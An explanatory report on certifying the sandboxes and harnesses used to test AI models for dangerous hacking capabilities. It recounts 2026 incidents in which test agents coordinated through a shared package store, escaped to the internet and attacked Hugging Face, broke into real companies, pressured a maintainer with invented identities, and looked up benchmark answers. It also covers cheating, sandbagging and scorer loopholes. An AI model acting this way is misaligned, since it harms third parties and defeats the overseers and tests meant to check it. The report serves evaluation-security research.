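# Certifying the Sandboxes and Harnesses Used to Test AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

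## What an evaluation environment is and what certifying it would mean

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and some governments run them too, mostly to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computers or designing a biological weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The developer lists the ways a model could cause harm and designs smaller tasks that stand in for those harms. If the model can do the tasks, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. The published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on such tests.

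An evaluation environment consists of a sandbox, a harness, and the networks, credentials and services they depend on. The sandbox is the isolated computer environment in which the model's actions take effect. The harness is the software that gives the model its task and tools, records what it does and scores the result. Whether someone should formally certify this environment matters now because in 2026 models being tested at several organisations reached real people and systems, including, in OpenAI's case, the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

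### A hacking test from start to finish

A capture-the-flag task hides a secret string, the flag, behind one or more security flaws. Anyone who retrieves the flag has shown that they can exploit those flaws. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 such tasks from hacking competitions into a test for AI models. One of them, MOTP, is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The target is a website with a login page that asks for a one-time password. The testers set up two Docker containers, which are isolated compartments that share one computer's operating system. The first holds a copy of the website's source code and Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. The second runs the website, and a private network connects the two. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the running website, so the model cannot pass by reading the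 files it already has.

The harness starts by sending the model a short text with the goal, the website's address and a list of files. The model can only answer in text, but its answer can include a command, such as one that prints the file login.php. The harness extracts the command and passes it to the sandbox, which runs it. The harness then adds the output to the model's next input, and the model writes another reply.

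In MOTP, login.php reveals the username and password (both are "admin"). Another file checks the one-time password with PHP's loose equality operator, which treats the boolean value true as a match for almost any password. A model that notices this can write a login request that bypasses the check, send it to the second container and find the flag in the response. The model then submits the flag, and the scorer compares it with the stored answer, giving a 1 if they match and a 0 otherwise.

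Zhang and colleagues write each round of this loop as three functions:

- response, action = Act(memory)
- new state, observation = Execute(old state, action)
- new memory = Update(memory, response, observation)

The model supplies only Act, while Execute and Update are environment code. In Zhang and colleagues' agent, memory holds the original prompt plus the last three rounds, so the harness determines how much of its own work the model can still see.

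The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has an open-source testing framework called Inspect with much the same parts. The capture-the-flag example in AISI's *Tutorial* uses about two dozen lines of code to specify a prompt, one tool for shell commands and another for Python, a Docker sandbox, a scorer that looks for the flag in the submitted answer, and a limit of 30 messages and three attempts. Every run leaves a log that a person can read afterwards. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains.

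Cutting off a container's network access does not restrict programs running outside it. AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that custom tools and scorers may still reach the internet, as may the standard web-search tool. An evaluation environment can therefore have internet access even when its sandbox does not. Larger organisations have more infrastructure around the sandbox. OpenAI's research environment, for example, included an internal store of software packages so that models could install what they needed without contacting public servers, and many test runs shared one credential for it.

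The vocabulary is unsettled, which would make requirements harder to draft. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" only for what faces the model, such as prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian government's cyber security website published in November 2026, uses the word more broadly, to include monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "sandbox" for the whole instrumented experiment. Certificates for "the harness" or "the sandbox" could therefore cover quite different things, depending on the definition used.

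### Containment and measurement validity

An evaluation environment has two functions. One is containment, which means keeping the model's actions from reaching anything outside the test. The other is measurement validity, which means the score should reflect the capability the test is meant to measure. Most parts of the environment serve both functions to some degree.

| Part | What the tester relies on it to do | Duty |
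|---|---|---|
| Task files and target server | Be solvable, and give up the flag only to a successful attack | Measurement validity |
| Harness loop and tools | Send the model's commands into the sandbox and nowhere else, and return the true output | Both |
| Sandbox | Keep those commands away from the host computer and from other runs | Both |
| Networks, credentials and shared services | Allow what the task needs and no more | Both, since an open network also lets a model look up answers |
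| Scorer | Give credit for the flag and for nothing else | Measurement validity |
| Log | Keep a complete record that the model cannot alter | Both |

An environment can do well on one duty and badly on the other. Suppose the MOTP website crashes before the model gets to it. Nothing escapes, so containment is perfect, but the model scores 0 on a task that nobody could have solved. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a script for each task that carries out a known solution and an automatic probe that checks whether the target server is up. *Cybench* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 ready-made tests for Inspect, similarly lets testers run the known solutions to confirm that the challenges are solvable.

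Such checks do not catch everything, and maintainers sometimes have to choose which kind of error to accept. In February 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a set of hacking tasks that originated at Google DeepMind, changed how the scorer responds when it cannot read the flag from the sandbox. Instead of raising an error, it now marks the answer incorrect and attaches an explanation. A fault in the environment is therefore counted as a failure of the model unless somebody reads the explanation.

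The opposite case is a realistic test that fails to contain the model. Real attackers have internet access, so AISI gave it to the agents (models that act through tools over many steps) in one of its hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that a few of the agents used that access against real targets outside the task.

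The two duties also conflict in less obvious ways. The InterCode benchmark has 100 capture-the-flag tasks, but Inspect Evals' *InterCode* runs only 78 of them because the other 22 need internet access. Leaving those out makes sense if the sandbox must stay offline, but the resulting percentage then covers only hacking without internet access, and readers have to guess what the model could do with it.

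Singh and colleagues' rule for cases like these is that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but any other claim needs its own evidence. A claim about how a system will behave once deployed can then be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so excellent containment does not make up for a scorer that miscounts. A single overall grade for an evaluation environment would hide such a weakness, and it seems more sensible to grade containment and measurement separately.

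### Why the model's own safeguards are off

A commercial chatbot will probably refuse a request to break into a server, because developers train their models to decline such requests. Many developers also run classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous use and block it. These protections interfere with capability evaluations. A model that refuses to attack the MOTP website scores 0, as does a model that doesn't know how, so the tester cannot tell the two apart from the score. OpenAI therefore lists refusals among the things that can spoil a capability result.

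The remedy is to remove the protections. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, without the classifiers that guard its public products, to estimate the most the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to judge what malicious users might get out of a model, evaluators may also need versions without safety training and permission to train the model further themselves.

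In ordinary use, a model's refusal training and the classifiers around it limit the harm its hacking skill can do. In the test, the developer has removed some or all of these safeguards, leaving the environment to contain a model that has been told to attack something and may be the most capable the company has ever built. The Australian guidance for tests with reduced or disabled safeguards cautions against relying on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards alone. AISI likewise advises users not to rely on restricted user accounts inside a container, since a capable model may gain full control of the container. In some tests, AISI even instructs the model to escape in order to study attacks on the sandbox itself.

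### Certification, accreditation and assurance level

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. For a car's periodic roadworthiness certificate, for example, an authorised inspector checks the brakes, lights and tyres against a list and signs the result. The certificate does not cover how the owner drives or the state of the tyres six months later.

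Accreditation is a formal statement that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work. For a garage that inspects cars, it means that the mechanics and equipment are good enough to do the inspections. A certificate from a garage that nobody has vetted gives little assurance, so certification schemes generally need accreditation as well.

An assurance level grades how thoroughly someone has examined a product's security claims. It doesn't measure how secure the product is or how many protections it has, though people often read it that way. Suppose a tester has only read the maker's brochure for a bicycle lock with two bolts and an alarm, while a locksmith has spent a month trying and failing to open a lock with one bolt. The second lock has the higher assurance level, despite having fewer features. Similarly, a sandbox with many firewalls, filters and monitors can still have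 a very low assurance level if nobody outside the team that built it has ever attacked it.

Governments and industry already certify computer products in a similar way. The two best-known schemes are Common Criteria, an international standard for examining the security claims of IT products, and FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which encrypt and decrypt data.

### The case for certifying the environment

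The proposal is to do something similar for evaluation environments. An authorised body would publish requirements, an accredited laboratory would examine an environment against them, and the certificate would state which version passed and at what assurance level. A regulator who read that a new model had failed every hacking task would then know how thoroughly the test environment had been examined. Barnett and Thiergart make a related proposal, that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review them. Their list of assumptions, which they call non-exhaustive, covers the choice of threats, the choice of tasks and the effort to draw out the model's full ability. They leave unstated the assumptions that the sandbox contains the model and that the scorer works.

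One reason to certify the environment rather than the model is that environments outlast models. Singh and colleagues describe a test apparatus as a set of eight elements: the system under test, the world around it, the boundary, the inputs that testers can vary, the monitoring, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the remaining risk. When a new model arrives, the first of these changes, but much of the rest can in principle stay the same. Organisations also share environments. AISI has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxing tools. According to AISI, Apollo gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. One thorough examination of a shared environment could serve every organisation that uses it, and might find a flaw that would otherwise affect them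 all.

People can also write a specification for a sandbox and check the sandbox against it. They can't do this for a model's capabilities because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, developers do not know what a model will be able to do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. By default, Inspect generates a configuration in which the container has no network access, and an examiner can read that setting, try to get around it and report what happened. This argument is stronger for containment than for measurement validity. The claim that no traffic leaves except to two named addresses is true or false of a given installation. Inspecting the software will not settle whether capturing flags is a fair measure of hacking ability, because that depends on the tasks and on what someone wants to conclude from them.

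Finally, every result depends on the environment. In one of AISI's simulated network attacks, which OpenAI cites, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A developer that had stopped at 10 million would have judged the model less capable and might have released it with weaker safeguards.

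A certificate would apply to one version of the software in one configuration, but testers can change both. A custom network configuration in Inspect replaces the default that shuts off the internet, and AISI leaves security updates to whoever runs the software. If an examination takes months, users could have already replaced the software by the time it is certified. The model under test may also be better at finding flaws than the laboratory that examined the sandbox.

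## How evaluation environments failed to contain models in 2026

In 2026, models acted outside their tests in environments run by OpenAI, AISI, and two private testing firms, Irregular and Frontier Security. The incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, and one of OpenAI's, occurred in Irregular's environment. Most of what is known comes from the organisations involved. Outside researchers seem to have published a detailed review of only one case, the attack on Hugging Face.

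### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI gave each run its own container and controlled the container's network connections separately. The runs shared an internal package store, JFrog's Artifactory, which had its own internet connection so that it could download packages. A model that gained control of Artifactory could therefore reach the internet even if its own container could not.

The trouble started during training in May, two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory was working as a message board. They could do this with the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting any flaw. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident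 and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigating staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. But the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents continued until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on 4 July.

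A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to evidence that agents had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving the shared credential to new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it on 27 June.

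These repairs closed particular holes, but many runs could still reach a package store with an internet connection, which was what had made the holes dangerous. On 8 July agents found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store, and they used further flaws to get back onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. From 11 to 13 July, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

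Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, triggered by a different group of actions against OpenAI's infrastructure. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the intrusion. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

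OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, work on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

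The agents that looked for a way out of the sandbox usually had an impossible task. Some ExploitGym tasks unintentionally name a security flaw that nobody can exploit. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This defect in the test made agents more likely to try to escape, and a review of containment alone could easily have missed it.

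The review is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the account of the 27 June decision relies solely on OpenAI's statements. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

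### Irregular's environment

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic started checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have obtained internet access. The search found three incidents across six runs, all in an environment operated by Irregular, which builds and runs hacking tests for AI companies.

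The machines were connected to the internet, although the environment was supposed to be a sealed, simulated network and Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about it until the review.

In the most serious incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was meant to attack, found a real company with the same name online and broke into that instead. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the code in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,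 then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, identified the incidents the following day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone monitoring it live would have had a good chance to step in.

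A fourth incident came to light in August, when Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR to review. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had first searched only the runs it believed could have had internet access, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of runs that also turned out to have it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as serious, so the total stands at four incidents in seven runs.

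A first search for incidents can miss some, which is a reason to be careful when an organization's first search finds none. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm's engineers normally check that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real business, but they missed a little-known domain that matched this one. Internet access had been left on unintentionally, and a handful of models targeted the real site. Irregular says this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, but it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of producing at least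 one incident.

Ordinary security monitoring also works poorly in this kind of test because the model is supposed to attack things. Existing tools flag most of its legitimate work as suspicious, which makes the one attack on a real company hard to pick out. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so people have little time to read the logs.

The two companies give slightly different accounts. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario and treats the later disclosures as the same underlying problem. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. The difference matters to anyone examining the environment, because a badly chosen name in one scenario is a much smaller defect than a network setting shared by several.

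The problem also affected other customers. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told it about the problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular. One of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access. According to people who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, and it changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular does not name its customers but confirms that the incident with the fictional name involved several of them. It is unclear when Meta first noticed. A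 letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked the company for that date, a description of the misconfiguration and the internal standards governing isolation in such tests.

One faulty environment thus affected models from three companies, and it came to light because one customer went back through its own transcripts.

### AISI's open connection and the Kimi K3 test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions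 caused real-world harm.

The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, and none of them tried to break out. But there was no effective limit on what they could do with the internet connection they had. OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it did not specify how they could use the open internet. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

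AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines, the fastest response in any of the cases. But AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself, so the alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the activity began.

The open connection also undermined the separation between runs because, as with Artifactory, it gave agents in separate sandboxes a shared place to write. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's model reused an access token that another company's agent had left on GitHub.

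The Kimi K3 incident spoiled a test but was less serious, because the model does not appear to have attacked anybody. Frontier Security ran a hacking benchmark on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in an environment it expected to block outside access. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the model discovered it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's public repository and searched it for solutions.

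Frontier had used AISI's Inspect framework, and Forkast describes the technical cause as contested. Inspect's Docker sandbox blocks internet access by default, but Inspect runs a model's commands without any sandbox unless the tester chooses one. Whether the fault lay in the tool or in how Frontier used it therefore depends on which sandbox, if any, Frontier chose.

### Whether the environment or the model was at fault

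In July Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. It said Claude had been wrong about where it was because Anthropic had told it that there was no internet. By September the company had changed its mind. It now thinks that it gave too much weight to what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

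Anthropic based the change partly on experiments with the PyPI run. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence the model could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to the real world because the replication was a simulation. Still, the September reading is easier to believe than the July one because it is less flattering to the company.

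Irregular argues that its incident shows nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, because the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. The argument is fair for capability but much weaker for behaviour, since being able to break into a site does not explain why a model would choose to.

Among models that had the same kind of access, AISI's totals imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. This rough comparison suggests that the model matters a good deal, but the runs were not independent, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left online. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the permitted scope. AISI does not think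 this fully explains the behaviour, as agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. It was also unsure when, or how far, the agents understood that their targets were real. In October AISI published a follow-up on Mythos 5's conduct, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

OpenAI calls its own case misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models acted against their developers' intentions. But in its tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. Because a harness is part of the environment, it is hard to separate the model's share of the blame from the environment's.

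The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the AI companies had staged the incidents to show off their products. Staging would not easily explain why Hugging Face reported an intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, or why a government institute found similar behaviour in its own tests.

Anthropic's final position is that its models behaved badly and that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. The second point matters more for certification, because a test environment must also contain models that behave badly. AISI likewise concludes that containment should not depend on whether the model tries to leave.

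### Four kinds of cause

| Cause | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Unknown flaw | OpenAI's package store, and then Hugging Face's own systems |
| Misconfiguration | Irregular's environment, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; apparently also Frontier Security's sandbox |
| Permitted access misused | AISI's open internet connection; the package credential that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages |
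| Warning not acted on | OpenAI in late May and on 27 June, and only in part on 5 July |

Misconfiguration affected the most companies and was technically the simplest failure, since trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment would probably have exposed it. The unknown flaws were harder to foresee because nobody can list them in advance, although an examiner could have asked what would happen if an agent took over the package store. AISI's environment was configured as its staff intended, but their judgement about the risk had become outdated.

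The Hugging Face attack belongs in three of the four rows. The agents escaped through new flaws, but they had first organised themselves using a credential that worked as designed. OpenAI's staff had also seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the intrusion. Even a flawless examination of the software would not have changed the advice the on-call responders gave on 27 June.

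## How a faulty harness gives a wrong result

The incidents of 2026 were mainly failures of containment. A harness can also fail at measurement, by giving a score that is too low or too high. Measurement errors are easier to miss because no outside company notices an intrusion and complains. A score that is too low is the more dangerous error because it may lead a developer to release a harmful model, while one that is too high may lead to unnecessary restrictions.

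*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the capability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer gives credit if and only if the model completed the task. Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), including Cybench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

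### Faults that make a dangerous model look safe

Broken tools are probably the most common fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a code library that would not load. Agents can often work around such obstacles, so the environment did not necessarily cause all of these failures. But someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a task failed because of the model or its environment.

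A benchmark can contain tasks that no model can complete. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because the websites had changed since the benchmark came out. This made the best open-source agent's score 28 percentage points too low.

An impossible task can also lead a model to try to break out of its test environment, as it did when OpenAI's agents looked for a way out of ExploitGym. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that an accidental misconfiguration by AISI had made unsolvable. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

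A harness can run without errors and still understate a model's ability by stopping it too early. AISI measures hacking ability partly by a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raises the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

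The error is also growing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, finds that fixed budgets can understate newer models by more than older ones. In AISI's hacking tests, the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a small budget understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

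The number of attempts a harness allows also affects the result. A model that breaks into a server on 5% of its attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one. An attacker using the same model has a 64% chance of getting in at least once in 20 independent attempts.

A test can also give a wrong result if the model recognises it as a test, because the model might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each closed-source developer scored highest in its family.

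Models can tell they are being tested partly because of defects in the environment, which testers can repair. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish awareness caused by the task itself from awareness caused by an unrealistic environment, such as tool outputs that look fake. To separate the two, they took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant, and had a model summarise the tasks. They then ran the same tasks in a simulation that copied Claude Code's tools and instructions. When shown a real transcript and a simulated one, most models did worse than chance at identifying the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated task was an opportunity to sabotage safety research, every model tested still judged it more like a test than the real work.

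It is much less clear whether models act on this recognition in capability evaluations. Li and colleagues measured only whether models, when asked, can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI cites an experiment in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove the relevant knowledge. In 52% of samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, yet it answered the questions correctly. Of the faults in this group, sandbagging has the weakest evidence of having distorted a real capability result, though it would also be the hardest to detect.

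### Faults that make a model look more capable than it is

The simplest way to pass a test without the skill is to find the answer. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating and had people check each successful case. On Cybench, it found that GPT-5 had three times solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and that o3, an older OpenAI model, had done so once. In another case, agents could read the answer in a configuration file inside the environment. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair old bugs in public software, o3 looked up a later, fixed version of the code in 2 of 498 tasks, far too few to change the result.

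Weak scorers can cause larger errors. CVE-Bench asks an agent to exploit known flaws in web software. One flaw lets an attacker work out what a database contains by making it pause and timing the response. The scorer checked the database's log for the pause command, but the log recorded the command even when the database hadn't carried it out. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. CAISI found other loopholes in its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer gave the model credit.

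Some of the largest figures in the audit are scores that an agent could get, whether or not any real model has scored that way. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service test, because the right response to an impossible request is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming work, an agent can score 100% by overwriting the hidden tests with one that always passes. Such results show that the scorer is unsound, but not how wrong any published score is.

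Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate of attempts at 14.1% for GPT-5.4. However, CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks.

When a model often cheats successfully, detecting the cheating may not be enough to make the result valid. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In some runs, the model's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. METR uses a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

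| How METR counts a cheating run | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

There is no clearly right way to count runs in which the model cheated. Marking them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. METR considered none of the figures robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR therefore depended partly on the developer for evidence that the harness was meant to provide independently.

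### How defects move a score across a threshold

Suppose a developer has decided to add stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Let *p* be the share of sound tasks that the model can solve, *b* the share of all tasks that are broken, and *f* the share that give credit for nothing. The measured score is then

score = (1 − b − f) × p + f

With no defects, a model with *p* = 60% scores 60% and gets the safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym. If all of those tasks were broken, *b* would be 22% and the model would score 0.78 × 60%, or about 47%, so the developer would release it without the safeguards. One broken task in six is enough to lower this model's score to the 50% threshold. Defects can also raise scores. A model with *p* = 40% reaches the threshold if one task in six gives credit without a valid solution.

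The ExploitGym figure is probably an upper limit, since some unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than broken. The formula also assumes that the model would have solved the broken tasks at the same rate as the others. Repeating the test would not correct the score, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of 47%. Finding the broken tasks matters most, because the tester can then drop them and recover the 60%. A plausible score does not show that the tasks are sound. If 20% of tasks are broken and another 10% can be passed without the skill being tested, the same model scores an unremarkable 52%, even though 30% of the tasks do not measure that skill.

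### How aviation and car makers grade their tools

Other industries already have rules for software that never goes into the product but could make it unsafe. In aviation the main document is DO-330, which describes how to show that developers can rely on a tool for a particular job, a process called qualification. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recognises DO-330 as part of one acceptable way, but not the only one, to show that aircraft software meets the safety rules.

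The first step is to decide whether the tool needs qualifying. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that it does only if developers use it to replace, reduce or automate a required step and nobody independently verifies its output. Most projects therefore don't qualify their compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A compiler could easily introduce an error, but the developers test the finished software anyway.

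If the tool does need qualifying, its qualification level depends on what its errors could do and on how critical the aircraft software is. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes the levels. For the most critical software, called level A, a tool must meet tool qualification level 1, the strictest, if its output becomes part of the aircraft's software and it could therefore insert an error. A tool that could only miss an error, but which developers also use to justify cutting other checks, needs level 4. Ordinary test tools need level 5. Level 1 takes much more work than level 5. It has 76 objectives, while level 5 has 14, none of which requires evidence about how the tool's makers developed it.

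The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, asks the same two questions but grades the answer to the second. Siemens summarises the definitions. Tool impact is 1 if the tool cannot introduce or miss an error that matters for safety, and 2 otherwise. Tool detection runs from 1, high confidence that someone or something will prevent or catch the tool's malfunction, to 3, little or no such confidence. Together they give a tool confidence level:

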